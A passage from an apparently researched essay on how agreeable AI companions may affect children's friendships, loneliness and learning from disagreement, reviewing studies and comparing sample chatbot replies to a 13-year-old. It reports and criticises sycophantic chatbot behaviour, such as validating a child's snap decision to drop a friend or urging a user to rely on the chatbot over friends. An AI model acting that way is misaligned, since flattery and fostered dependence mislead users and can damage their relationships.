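An agreeable chatbot might also do harm by taking the place of a person who would have been better company. A team led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to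 be an ideal supportive friend who would listen to students, validate their feelings and check in on them.

Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end of the two weeks. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the reduction as around 9%. Students who texted Sam were in a less negative mood after texting than those who wrote in a journal. Like the trial of sycophantic AI, this study found that a chatbot could make people feel better during a conversation without improving their relationships.

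Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, but the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards another student. Li thinks this may be why the chatbot didn't help with loneliness, because people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. A student can cheer up a partner who is dreading an exam, but can't support Sam in this way because Sam doesn't take exams.

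The study didn't test this explanation separately, and Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, mentions others. A fellow student can invite you to a study group or a party. The human pairs had also met briefly in person before texting, which may have helped them trust each other. A third of them exchanged contact details at the end, so some of the benefit could have come from the prospect of a new friend.

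The study also didn't test sycophancy. Sam was supportive, but the researchers didn't compare it with a less agreeable chatbot, so we can't tell whether a more argumentative Sam would have reduced loneliness or just irritated people. They also didn't find that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and it did about as well as writing one sentence a day.

These students were the youngest adults in any of the experiments, and they were surrounded by people their own age. Most weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to people who are more isolated, such as elderly adults.

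## What could an agreeable companion cost a growing child?

An agreeable AI companion could take up time that a child would otherwise spend with friends. It could also lead the child to expect friends to be as accommodating, or give bad advice that prolongs a quarrel. Researchers have not shown that any of this happens to children. Lost time is probably a minor problem for most children, because they rarely or never use chatbots for company, but it could be serious for a few heavy users. Bad advice could affect more children, since one conversation at the wrong moment might be enough to prolong a quarrel.

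### How many children use AI socially

Survey results vary widely depending on the questions used. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Only 2.7% had used a chatbot for mental health support, and nearly all of them were also getting help from friends, family or professional services.

In June, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, published much higher figures from a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 (Local News Matters, *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help*, 2026). According to Lamplighter (2026), 37% said they had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI, and 40% had used one to practise conversations or social skills.

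Both surveys could be right. "Mental health support" sounds like treatment, while a "personal problem" could be something as ordinary as an unfair maths teacher. American children may also use chatbots differently from English ones. Ofcom's finding that 9% of young British chatbot users said they had used one for company falls somewhere in between.

Young people rarely open a chatbot mainly for social reasons. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that learning and looking things up were by far the most common uses among teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France.

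A minority of children use AI much more than the rest and seem to depend on it more. About one in four children in the Common Sense Media survey used AI daily. Lamplighter reports that 42% of daily users thought giving up AI for a month would be difficult, compared with 20% of all the children who used it. Heavy use may have made these children dependent, or they may use AI heavily because they have nobody else to ask.

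### Less practice with friends

A companion would deprive a child of useful conflict only if the child spent a good deal of time with it that would otherwise have been spent with friends. The child would also have to miss disagreements they would have learned from, and be left with too few of them.

A rough, illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the first two conditions. Its inputs are assumptions, because counts of adolescents' disagreements vary too much with how researchers ask about them to give a firm starting rate. Surveys of companion use also provide better information about how many children have tried companions than about how many hours they spend with them.

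Suppose a teenager spends 14 hours a week with friends outside lessons and disagrees with one of them every two hours, or seven times a week. An occasional user talks to a companion for 20 minutes a week, and a heavy user for an hour a day. The table shows how many disagreements with friends each user would still have.

| Where the companion's time comes from | Occasional user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
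| All of it from time with friends | 6.8 a week (2% fewer) | 3.5 a week (50% fewer) |
| A quarter of it from time with friends | Just under 7 a week (0.6% fewer) | 6.1 a week (12.5% fewer) |

In the worse case, the occasional user misses only about one disagreement every six weeks, but the heavy user could miss half of all disagreements. The percentages would be the same for a more argumentative teenager, as long as disagreements are spread evenly over the time spent with friends.

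The heavy user's worst case is unlikely. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that a typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen media for entertainment, so an hour with a companion could easily replace an hour of videos. The calculation also leaves out disagreements with siblings and classmates. If the teenager has another 14 of those a week, losing 3.5 disagreements means losing a sixth of the total.

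Averages could hide the problem, though. Suppose that the 7% or so of British children online who use chatbots for company all began having half as many disagreements with friends. The average for all British children online would fall by less than 4%. A survey could easily miss that, although the change would be large for the children concerned.

Having fewer disagreements may not matter much. Laursen and Hafen suspect that children get most of the benefit from a fairly small number of constructive conflicts, so a teenager who goes from seven a week to four could still have plenty.

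When a child uses the companion may matter more than how long she uses it. For example, two friends might fall out at school, and one of them would normally ring the other that evening because she is bored and misses her. If an hour of chatting with a companion keeps her entertained instead, she misses the one conversation in which she would have practised repairing the friendship. The calculation would count this as half a disagreement because it treats every hour as equally valuable.

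In the three-week trial, flattery did not reliably change how much time adults spent with other people, but 13-year-olds don't decide how to spend their evenings the way adults do. A better test would follow children from before they started using a companion and ask them to keep diaries of their time with friends, their disagreements and how those disagreements ended.

### Expecting friends to be as agreeable

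Even if a companion takes no time away from a child's friends, it could also change what the child wants from them. Friends forget things, get bored and want to talk about their own problems. A child who is used to a companion that does none of this might start to see friends as selfish and put less effort into keeping them.

This could only happen if children saw the companion as comparable to a friend, and some do. In a British survey described in Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new "go to" for millions of children*, 35% of children who used chatbots said talking to one was like talking to a friend. The University of Oulu's *Does your child have a friend who is an AI?* reports that many of the 10- to 12-year-olds at a 2025 workshop in Finland called AI a friend. The Finnish findings are preliminary, and children use the word "friend" loosely,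 sometimes even for a stuffed animal.

Children would then have to carry the expectation over to people, and this step has much less support. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing* argues that conversational AI will reshape how children interpret social situations, because its output does not come from lived experience or a personal stake in what happens. This argument is theoretical, and even if it is right, the change might not be for the worse.

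The more direct evidence comes from adults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Some worried that the app had changed what they expected from real relationships. Such a change could also explain why users of the sycophantic AI in the three-week trial had slightly lower social satisfaction.

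Children have had less practice with friends than these adults, but they do deal with people who treat them in very different ways. A girl whose grandmother lets her win every card game soon finds out that her cousins won't, and she usually adjusts. She may learn to think of a chatbot like her grandmother, as something that is always nice to her by nature. How well this works probably depends on how much time she spends with her cousins.

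Higher expectations would also be good for some children. A boy whose friends regularly humiliate him could benefit from noticing that conversation can be kinder. The worry is that a child will stop being able to tell a cruel friend from one who merely disagrees.

To find out, researchers would need to ask children what they expect of a good friend, then ask again after some of them had used an agreeable companion for several months. They would also need to ask the children's friends, who might notice a change first.

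### Bad advice about a real quarrel

A chatbot's bad advice can prolong a quarrel only if the child tells the chatbot about the quarrel and acts on the advice. The quarrel also has to go worse than it would have if the child had asked someone else or nobody.

According to The Decoder, 23% of the child users in the British survey had asked chatbots for advice, on matters from everyday questions to mental health, and 40% had no concerns about following the advice. The survey did not measure how many followed it.

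Younger children also seem willing to ask AI about other people. Kim Astor, of Uppsala University in Sweden, and three colleagues tested this in an experiment published in September 2026, which SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes. They tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child could ask either ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad, or a parent, who was waiting in another room with a phone. Only the source the child chose would answer.

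Each child had 21 questions to ask. Seven were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word as a baby. The other seven were about making sense of people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

The researchers scored the choices from −7, for always choosing the parent, to 7, for always choosing the AI. The table shows their averages converted to the number of questions on which children chose the AI.

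| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Making sense of other people | 4.9 of 7 | 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 of 7 | 1.4 of 7 |

The children chose the AI about as often for questions about people as for questions about facts, so they did not seem to think understanding people was a parent's job. It is less surprising that they chose the AI for facts. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) reports that by age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a parent, teacher or friend.

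SmarterArticles reports that 82% of the children said the AI could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. That awareness may not protect them from flattery, because a child can know that a chatbot gets things wrong without suspecting that it tends to take their side.

Astor and colleagues did not ask the children why they chose as they did. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with an AI that knew their names and interests, so some of the appeal may have been novelty. They all lived in the same Swedish university city and used the same AI system.

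The experiment also doesn't show whom children would ask about their own quarrels. The children tended to choose the AI for questions about other people but strongly preferred a parent for questions about their own lives, and "Why is Elsa cross with me?" is both. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A parent may also know Elsa and remember that she was cross last week for the same reason.

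In the adult experiments, people who got sycophantic replies about a dispute were less willing to apologise than people who got critical ones, which suggests that a child who does ask a chatbot could become less willing too. Suppose a boy tells his friend's secret and the friend stops speaking to him. A chatbot correctly tells him that he meant no harm, so he decides to wait until the friend calms down. But the friend is waiting for an apology, and may start eating lunch with somebody else before either of them says anything.

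But a parent or best friend also usually hears only one side and may accept it just as readily, and a loyal ten-year-old might well recommend revenge. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorsed people's conduct much more often than human advisers did, but those advisers were strangers answering adults. Nobody has compared a chatbot's advice about a playground quarrel with the advice of a child's close friend.

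Researchers have not shown that AI advice makes children's quarrels last longer. They could ask children about a current quarrel and whom they turned to for advice, then check a week later whether the children had made up. But to separate the effect of the advice from the seriousness of the quarrel, they would have to assign the advice at random, and it would be wrong to give children advice that the researchers expected to be bad. Researchers could instead compare an ordinary chatbot with one trained to flatter less.

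### Children with few friends, or unkind ones

All three losses depend on the child having decent friends to practise with, which some children lack. A boy whose classmates mock him every lunchtime will miss very little constructive conflict if he spends lunch talking to an AI companion. In the research on how often adolescents disagree, more conflict in a poor relationship went with worse outcomes even at low levels of conflict, so avoiding it may be no loss and could be a relief.

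Other children use chatbots because they have no one else to speak to. Internet Matters reports that this is true of 12% of children and 23% of vulnerable children. Even if a child has no friends for a companion to replace, the companion could make looking for some seem less urgent.

A Chinese study described in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) offers some grounds for hope. It followed college students with severe loneliness who used Replika, a chatbot designed to recognise users' emotions. Their loneliness was lower after one, three and five months, and fell further than among students who relied on standard psychological support. They also became less socially anxious and more confident in dealing with people.

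That result is more encouraging than that of the two-week experiment, in which a supportive chatbot reduced first-year students' loneliness no more than a daily journal did. The Chinese students were much lonelier at the start and used the chatbot for longer, which could explain the difference. If a companion makes an anxious teenager confident enough to join a club, the teenager could have more friends, and more disagreements. The 40% of American children who reported practising conversations or social skills with AI may be hoping for something like this. But the participants were college students, so the study is only indirect evidence about a shy nine-year-old.

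Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* is less encouraging about companions for lonely people. They surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated their chats. About 12% said they used chatbots mainly for companionship. These users reported lower well-being than the others and tended to have fewer people to confide in.

The difference was larger among people who were more willing to tell chatbots private things. At average willingness, using chatbots mainly for companionship was associated with well-being 0.28 points lower on the researchers' scale. The gap was about 0.66 points for people one standard deviation more willing, and close to zero for people one standard deviation less willing.

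People who confide more in other people usually feel better. Researchers Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao suggest that confiding in chatbots may be different because they can't confide anything in return (Stanford, 2026). When a girl tells a friend she is scared of starting a new school, the friend may admit that she is scared too, and both feel less alone.

However, unhappy people may have more to disclose. Among the donated conversations in which users revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these users were probably struggling before these conversations. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether companionship with a chatbot lowers well-being or low well-being leads people to seek it.

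The finding about disclosure is also fragile. It appeared when the researchers identified companionship users by their main reason for using chatbots, but it was not statistically reliable when they used people's own descriptions of their relationship with a chatbot. By that second measure, about half the participants were companionship users. In the survey data, people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being, so the study does not support a general claim that chatbots make people miserable.

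People with few confidants had lower well-being, and the link was about as strong among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship as among everyone else. This counts somewhat against the hope that companions make up for a lack of friends, because we would expect a good substitute to weaken the link. But we don't know how these people felt before they started, so we can't rule out that the chatbot had helped and they were still worse off than people with many friends.

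None of the participants was under 18, although 42% were between 18 and 25. Teenagers who seek companionship from AI may also be lonelier than other teenagers, and the English survey suggests that chatbot support often isn't enough for them. Dolan reports that about two-thirds of the students who had used a chatbot for their mental health still wanted more support, even though nearly all of them were also getting help from people.

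## Can a machine take the place of a disagreeing peer?

A child who argues with another child faces someone of roughly equal standing who means what they say, wants something for themselves and might stop being a friend. A chatbot has none of these qualities in the ordinary sense. It may still improve a child's reasoning without them, because people have learned from opponents who were following a script. Social skill is harder for it to teach, since much of what a child has to learn is what other people want and will put up with.

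### Arguing with a friend or with your mother

Piaget thought children reason more with equals because an adult's word tends to end the discussion. Kruger tested this on 48 girls aged 7 to 10 from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta. Each girl had a friend and a mother willing to take part, and Kruger randomly assigned her to talk with one of them. The pair met alone at the girl's home, discussed two stories about sharing things fairly, and had to agree on the best solution to each. Kruger used interviews about similar stories to score the girl's own reasoning before and after the discussion.

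Girls who had talked to a friend averaged 35.3 afterwards on a scale where each step in moral reasoning is worth ten points, and girls who had talked to their mother averaged 32.5. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations and is barely significant on an ordinary two-sided test. The friend group had also started 0.8 points ahead, so it gained about two points more than the mother group, or a fifth of a step.

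The two groups did about the same amount of transactive talk, but of different kinds. With a friend, girls commented on the other person's idea without prompting in 12% of their turns, compared with 3% with their mothers. With their mothers, they mostly answered questions, such as why they preferred a solution. No girl asked her mother to explain or justify an idea. *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults* (Kruger and Tomasello, 1986), an earlier study of girls aged 7 and 11, had also found a difference in amount, with more transactive talk between friends.

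The mothers' question-and-answer style did not predict how well a girl reasoned afterwards. Girls did better when both partners commented on each other's ideas, or when the girl asked the questions and her partner answered. Together, these two styles accounted for 15% of the variation in the girls' later scores.

The kind of talk is a plausible explanation for why friends did better than mothers, but Kruger's 1992 study doesn't show that it explains most of the difference. Laursen and Hafen, citing a later paper by Kruger, write that it largely explains the advantage of peers over parents. Kruger drew a similar conclusion in 1992, but she did not check how much of the gap remained once she accounted for how the pairs had talked, and she worked out the styles after looking at the results.

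The girls who talked to their mothers are the more interesting group for AI design. The more a girl and her mother commented on each other's ideas, the better the girl reasoned afterwards. The correlation was 0.60, or 0.44 after controlling for how well she reasoned at the start. These conversations may have given the girls some of the benefit of talking to a peer, even though a mother is very different from a peer. Alternatively, the girls who exchanged more comments with their mothers may have been more confident and about to improve anyway.

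Other research, such as the Geneva village experiment with an adult, suggests that a partner can be useful without being an equal. Peers have not clearly outperformed adults across studies, and Kruger herself cites research in which children learned planning skills better from adults than from other children. Equal standing probably helps because it makes a partner easier to criticise. If so, a machine could help in the same way, provided children are willing to criticise it.

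### Do children give in to machines?

A chatbot knows far more than a child, but it does what she tells it. She might therefore accept its objection because the chatbot is clever, or ignore the objection because doing so has no consequences.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether children would give in to robots that were obviously wrong. They sat 22 children aged seven to nine, one at a time, at a table with three small humanoid robots. In each round, the child and the robots had to say aloud which of three lines on a screen matched another line in length. The robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

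In those rounds, the children made more mistakes than 21 others who did the task without robots, and 74% of their wrong answers were the ones the robots had just given. They did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots had not simply distracted them. Adults who took the same test went along with three people but not with three robots. We may therefore be unable to infer much about children's ability to resist a machine's opinion from that of adults.

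Children who copied a robot's wrong answer had presumably seen that it was wrong, so they were giving in without learning anything. This protective regulation would defeat the purpose of an AI that disagrees. According to research that Vollmer and colleagues review, people also conform more when the right answer is harder to see. The children could easily judge the lines by looking, but they can't check that way whether a joke was mean.

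However, three robots that all agree put more pressure on a child than one chatbot does. In older experiments with people, conformity fell sharply when just one member of the group disagreed with the others. The robots also turned to look at the child after some answers. An adult had introduced them as if they were fellow participants, so some children may have been deferring to the adult. Most importantly, Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children in a group with three other children. Children conform to each other too, so we can't conclude from this experiment that they give in more to machines.

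The Swedish experiment in which children could ask an AI or a parent questions is closer to how children use chatbots now. But it looked at whom children chose to ask, and the AI never contradicted anyone, so it doesn't show whether children would back down in an argument with one. A child who trusts a chatbot about the moon might still refuse to change her mind when it says she was unfair to her sister.

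### Does the other side have to mean it?

When Karl says that his glass holds more juice, Nina knows that he believes it. But a chatbot may disagree only because a developer told it to, which would make it a kind of devil's advocate.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had doubted for years that devil's advocates do much good, and in 1998 she began to test them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first experiment. Groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum, and all the comments that seemed to come from the others had been written in advance.

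In some groups, one of these supposed colleagues argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was the colleague's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants who believed the dissent was real wrote down thoughts on both sides of the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in defence of their own position, so the exercise seems to have strengthened the opinion it was meant to test.

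Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate privately disagreed with the position she argued and that another agreed with it, but they did not know what the third thought. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. People who had faced the real dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the advocates.

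The three advocates did equally badly. This is surprising for the one who agreed with what she was arguing, because everybody knew she meant it. She differed from the real dissenter only in that someone had asked her to speak. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. There is no point in trying to change the mind of a person who is playing a part.

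An AI that a parent or developer has visibly set to "challenge mode" would be in much the same position as that advocate, because a child who knows about the setting can attribute every objection to it. The challenging AI in the three-week trial was also a devil's advocate, but its instructions were hidden from its users, who may have taken its objections at face value.

But Nemeth's "real" dissenters were not sincere either. In the second experiment, an accomplice typed the same script in every condition, and only participants' beliefs about her varied. Much of the research on disagreement and learning also relied on insincere disagreement. The adult in Geneva who defended a badly built village knew it was wrong, and the French students' disagreeing partners did not exist. People can evidently benefit from an objection nobody holds, as long as they believe it is sincere.

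The easiest way for developers to get the benefit of peer disagreement would be to let children think that a chatbot has convictions like a person's. That would be hard to justify, and the benefit might not last, because a ten-year-old who finds out that the chatbot has been instructed to argue with everyone has a good reason to ignore it from then on.

A more honest option is to build an AI whose objections do not depend on a role. Suppose a boy says that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4. If the AI would have said 0.4 is bigger even if he had not stated an opinion, it is disagreeing with him because of what it computes about the numbers. An AI ordered to oppose him would have objected even if he had been right. Researchers also compare answers with and without a stated opinion to detect sycophancy, and the comparison does not require anyone to settle whether an AI has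 beliefs.

The AI should also change its answer when the boy gives a good reason and keep it when he gives a bad one. Nemeth's explanation suggests that this matters, because arguing is pointless if the other side can't be persuaded. Current chatbots are more likely to give in to anyone who insists than to be impossible to persuade, and a child learns little from winning just by insisting.

Even an AI that passed both tests would have to convince the child that it had. In the experiments on self-image that Hedrih described, people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, so they may discount even a well-founded objection. A child would need to see the AI agree with her when she is right and concede when she makes a good point, which could take many conversations.

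Nemeth's experiments also differ from research on children's learning. They measured how widely adults thought about open-ended problems, not whether someone came to understand decimals. The nearest substitute for a dissenter that Nemeth mentions to Schlitz comes from an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After choosing a stock to buy, its staff spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. The exercise doesn't need a sincere opponent, because building the case makes people think. But this is one firm's practice, and Nemeth offers no experiment to show that it works.

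### Two cartoon students who contradict each other

A US research group has tested software opponents that are obviously not people. Its programs teach students to spot flaws in scientific studies through animated characters, who discuss each study with the student and sometimes disagree about it.

In an experiment by Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, 32 American undergraduates each discussed four studies with two cartoon students, Mary and Chris. One study claimed that a diet pill worked because people who took it lost weight and people who took nothing did not. Chris might say that the two groups were the same in every other way, and Mary that they were not. The program then asked the undergraduate to decide. (The comparison group should have taken a dummy pill.)

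Mary and Chris were both right about one study and both wrong about another, and they disagreed about the other two. After four rounds of questions on each study, the undergraduates read an explanation. At the end, the undergraduates looked for the same kinds of flaw in new studies. They also watched videos of their own sessions and reported when they had felt confused, so that Lehman and Graesser could compare the more and less confused cases. The table shows how often the undergraduates found the flaw in the new studies that most resembled the originals.

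| What Mary and Chris had said | When the undergraduate was more confused | When the undergraduate was less confused |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 27% | 57% |
| Mary was right and Chris was wrong | 65% | 53% |
| Chris was right and Mary was wrong | 60% | 47% |
| Both were wrong | 22% | 50% |

Disagreement made no reliable difference overall. But in cases where undergraduates were more confused, they did much better when the characters had disagreed than when both had been right. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, report the same pattern in three other experiments, where the characters were a tutor and a fellow student. In those experiments, contradictions helped the people they confused and made no difference to the rest. This fits the idea of sociocognitive conflict, since a rival answer can only upset someone's thinking if they take it seriously.

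I would not put much weight on the figures in the table, though.

The 27% is only 3 of 11 cases, and the evidence that confusion changed the effect of disagreement is weak. Lehman and Graesser report p = .067, but the usual calculation for their statistic gives about .13.

The confused undergraduates who heard a disagreement also did only about as well as the less confused ones who heard two correct opinions. Someone who is still confused after two characters agree on the right answer is probably struggling with the subject. But even a strong student may be confused when the characters contradict each other. So the disagreement may have helped people learn, or it may just have changed who reported confusion.

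The same researchers have also had a program contradict the learner directly. *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) describes an experiment in which a cartoon tutor sometimes told students that their correct answers were wrong. According to D'Mello and Graesser, these students took longer over their next responses and spent more time studying an explanation. They learned more than students who got accurate feedback, but again only if they said the feedback had confused them.

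The cartoon characters' status seems to have mattered too. When the tutor and the fellow student agreed on a wrong answer, learners generally chose it more often than chance. When two fellow students agreed on a wrong answer, learners did no worse than chance. Lehman and Graesser suggest that people were more sceptical of the two students. These results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a developer could reduce deference by presenting an AI as a fellow learner instead of an expert. A child may soon stop believing in that role if the AI knows much more than a fellow learner would.

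Having two characters argue also spares the undergraduate from being told that she is wrong and lets her judge the argument. The French experiments suggest that people learn less when an objection makes them worry about their own ability, so this arrangement could suit children who take criticism badly. But it could also make the disagreement easier to ignore, because the learner has no answer of her own to defend.

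D'Mello and Graesser warn against deliberately confusing learners who are doing badly, have little motivation or are likely to give up. Confusion helps only if people work their way out of it. In Lehman's experiments, confused students learned when the program gave them a chance to stop and think.

For reasoning, a machine is a plausible substitute for a disagreeing peer. A child seems to need a rival answer that makes some sense, a reason to take it seriously and a chance to work on it. Scripted adults and invented partners have provided these, and cartoon characters may have too. Unlike a script, a language model could respond to the reason a child gives. It could also require agreement before a game continues, which would make it harder to ignore.

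It might even help that the child and the machine aren't friends. Laursen and Hafen note that strong emotion interferes with how people process information, and a girl who is afraid of losing her best friend may not think clearly about whales. But the undergraduates in these experiments were much older than the children who copied Snap, Crackle and Pop, and a machine can replace a peer in an argument only if the child is willing to argue back.

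### Something to want and something to lose

The two girls with one blanket disagree because each wants it. Suppose one of them is alone and argues with a chatbot about whether the blanket should be the roof or the floor of her den. The chatbot might make a better case for the floor than her friend would, and she would get practice at arguing. But she doesn't have to share the den with the chatbot, so if she ignores it and puts the blanket on the roof, nobody else has to sit on the cold ground.

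A chatbot can imitate wanting something, and children may accept the imitation. Vollmer and colleagues cite research in which people, especially younger ones, became attached to robots and were distressed when someone mistreated the robots. A child could therefore feel that she had hurt a machine's feelings and try to make amends. People can benefit from an opponent who only seems sincere, so they might also benefit from one who only seems hurt.

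The two cases differ in what the child is learning about. When an adult in Geneva defended the wrong answer about a rod, the rod did stick out at that end, so the child could discover something true about rods. When a child learns to get on with people, she needs to understand the other person's reaction. If a chatbot says it is upset that she told its secret, she learns how a developer's model describes being upset. That may resemble how her friend would feel, because language models learn from what people write. But her friend may go quiet for two days instead of explaining, and the child needs to learn to notice that too.

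A child also needs a reason to work through a disagreement, and with a friend, that reason is the risk of losing the friendship. She could lose a chatbot if the company withdrew it or a parent deleted it, but usually not by treating it unfairly. A developer could program a companion to end the relationship in response to unfair treatment, but the child would then be learning what that developer thinks should end a friendship.

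Some psychologists think that conflict affects people mainly through their relationships. On this view, as Laursen and Hafen describe it, constructive conflicts make a relationship more supportive, and that support helps the person. They cite a study in which more conflict was associated with worse friendships, which were associated with more depression. The evidence is correlational, but if the theory is right, settling a dispute with a chatbot would bring little of this benefit, because it wouldn't improve the child's friendships.

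A machine might still help a child learn parts of handling a quarrel. A shy boy could try out three ways of starting an apology and choose the one that sounds least like an excuse. He could practise staying calm when contradicted, or saying what he wants without shouting. Many American children say they already practise with AI, but that doesn't show the practice makes them better at handling a quarrel.

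In the texting experiment, first-year students showed less empathy towards a chatbot than towards another person. If children do too, a chatbot would give them less practice at considering someone else's feelings, however well it described its own. A child who rehearses an apology with a chatbot also still has to apologise to the friend, who may not accept it.

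## How should an AI disagree, and how much?

An AI that disagrees with a child should probably find out why the child holds the view, object to the point it has grounds to doubt, and change its answer if the child gives a good reason. Research on learning gives some support to each, although hardly any of it involves children arguing with AI. The case is much weaker for an AI that objects to everything, speaks harshly or keeps arguing until the child gives in.

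This also partly answers how much an AI should disagree. If it objects only when it has grounds to, how often it objects will depend on how often the child is mistaken, so developers don't need to set a quota.

### Four replies to a 13-year-old

Suppose Maya, who is 13, finds out that her friend Jess had some people round to watch a film on Saturday and didn't invite her. Maya tells a chatbot that she will never speak to Jess again. The table gives four possible replies.

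| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Agreeable | "That's so hurtful. You deserve friends who include you, and if Jess can't be bothered to, walking away is the strong thing to do." |
| Neutral | "There are different ways to see this. Jess may have left you out on purpose, or there may be another explanation. Some people would end the friendship, and others would talk to her first." |
| Combative | "You're overreacting. It was one film, and you don't even know why she didn't invite you. Dropping her over that is childish, and you'll regret it." |
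| Question-focused | "Finding out afterwards that you were left out really hurts. I'm not sure it means Jess doesn't want you as a friend, though. Has she done this before, or did something else make you think she meant it?" |

Nobody has tried these replies on teenagers, so any account of how Maya would react to them is a guess based mainly on research with adults.

She would probably like the agreeable reply best. But it treats her suspicion about Jess as a fact, though Jess may not know anything is wrong, and it praises a decision she made while upset. Adults who got replies like this about a dispute were surer that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than adults who got critical ones.

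Nothing in the neutral reply is false, but Maya could easily take it as permission, because it lists the plan she already has among the things people do. When Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, people heard approval in them.

The combative reply rightly points out that Maya doesn't know why Jess left her out. But she can't accept that point without also accepting that she is childish. She may argue back, or type "fine" and close the app. The AI also has no basis for telling her that she will regret it.

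The question-focused reply makes the same point without the insult. It also states a doubt, so Maya doesn't have to guess where the questions are leading. The AI's next reply should depend on her answer. If Jess has left her out five times and laughed about it, ending the friendship may be sensible, and the AI should say so. If this was the first time, Maya may notice that she has assumed the worst.

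This reply could fail too. Maya may only want sympathy. Or she may answer "she just did", and then a second and third question would feel like an interrogation.

OpenAI (2025) discusses a similar case in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A user is thinking of cutting off all their friends, who "never understand me anyway". In the reply OpenAI recommends, the chatbot sympathises, warns that talking to nobody could be lonelier in the long run, and asks whether the user has considered telling the friends how they feel. In the reply OpenAI marks as a violation, the chatbot agrees that people let you down and suggests that the user rely on it instead.

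The recommended reply is a kind way to disagree. But it doesn't include a question about what the friends did, so someone whose friends were bullying them could get the same advice.

### Asking for reasons first

An AI needs to know Maya's reasons before it can respond to them, as transactive discussion requires. A question can also help by itself. When one of Berkowitz's students had to explain what they meant by "normally", they ended up with a more precise view.

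Questions alone may not be enough, though. In Kruger's study, mothers' questions did not predict how well their daughters reasoned afterwards, but comments on each other's ideas did. If a chatbot never gives an opinion, a child has nothing to comment on.

Designers use "productive friction" to mean difficulty they deliberately keep in an interaction because they expect it to benefit the user. In the closest AI trial, which concerns writing, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six versions of a chatbot that each added some friction to every exchange (*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*). Twenty-four adults each wrote eight short paragraphs on subjects such as nuclear power. They wrote one with each version, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. Later in the same session, after a break for arithmetic, they tried to recall what they had written.

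| How people wrote | Feeling that the writing was their own (1 to 5) | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.7 | Highest average recall, at 0.88 out of 1 |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 4.3 | Recall of 0.78, but about three minutes slower than the ordinary chatbot |
| Chatbot that required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as it got | 3.9 | Largest rise in frustration |
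| Chatbot that replied with one sentence at a time | 3.4 | About six messages per task, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot |
| Chatbot that showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 | Almost as frustrating as the 20-word minimum |
| Chatbot that made people draft their own answer first | 3.0 | Smallest rise in frustration, but no reliable improvement in recall |
| Chatbot that showed its reply only while people held down four keys | 3.0 | Occupied both hands |
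| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 | Recall of 0.38 |

The chatbot that only asked questions did best of the six. One participant found it "pretty helpful" because the questions suggested what to think about. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting information, so the questions hindered them. Maya has also made up her mind and may feel the same, but she settled on a plan without knowing why Jess left her out, so a question could still help her learn something.

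Asking people for a draft first helped less than we might expect. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then let the chatbot write the rest. An AI that asked for Maya's reasons and then gave a complete verdict might have the same problem, because she could stop thinking once she had the verdict.

People who wrote without AI had the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall, and on average they finished faster than with any of the six versions. Friction restored only some of what people lost with the ordinary chatbot, so for some homework it may be better to switch the chatbot off.

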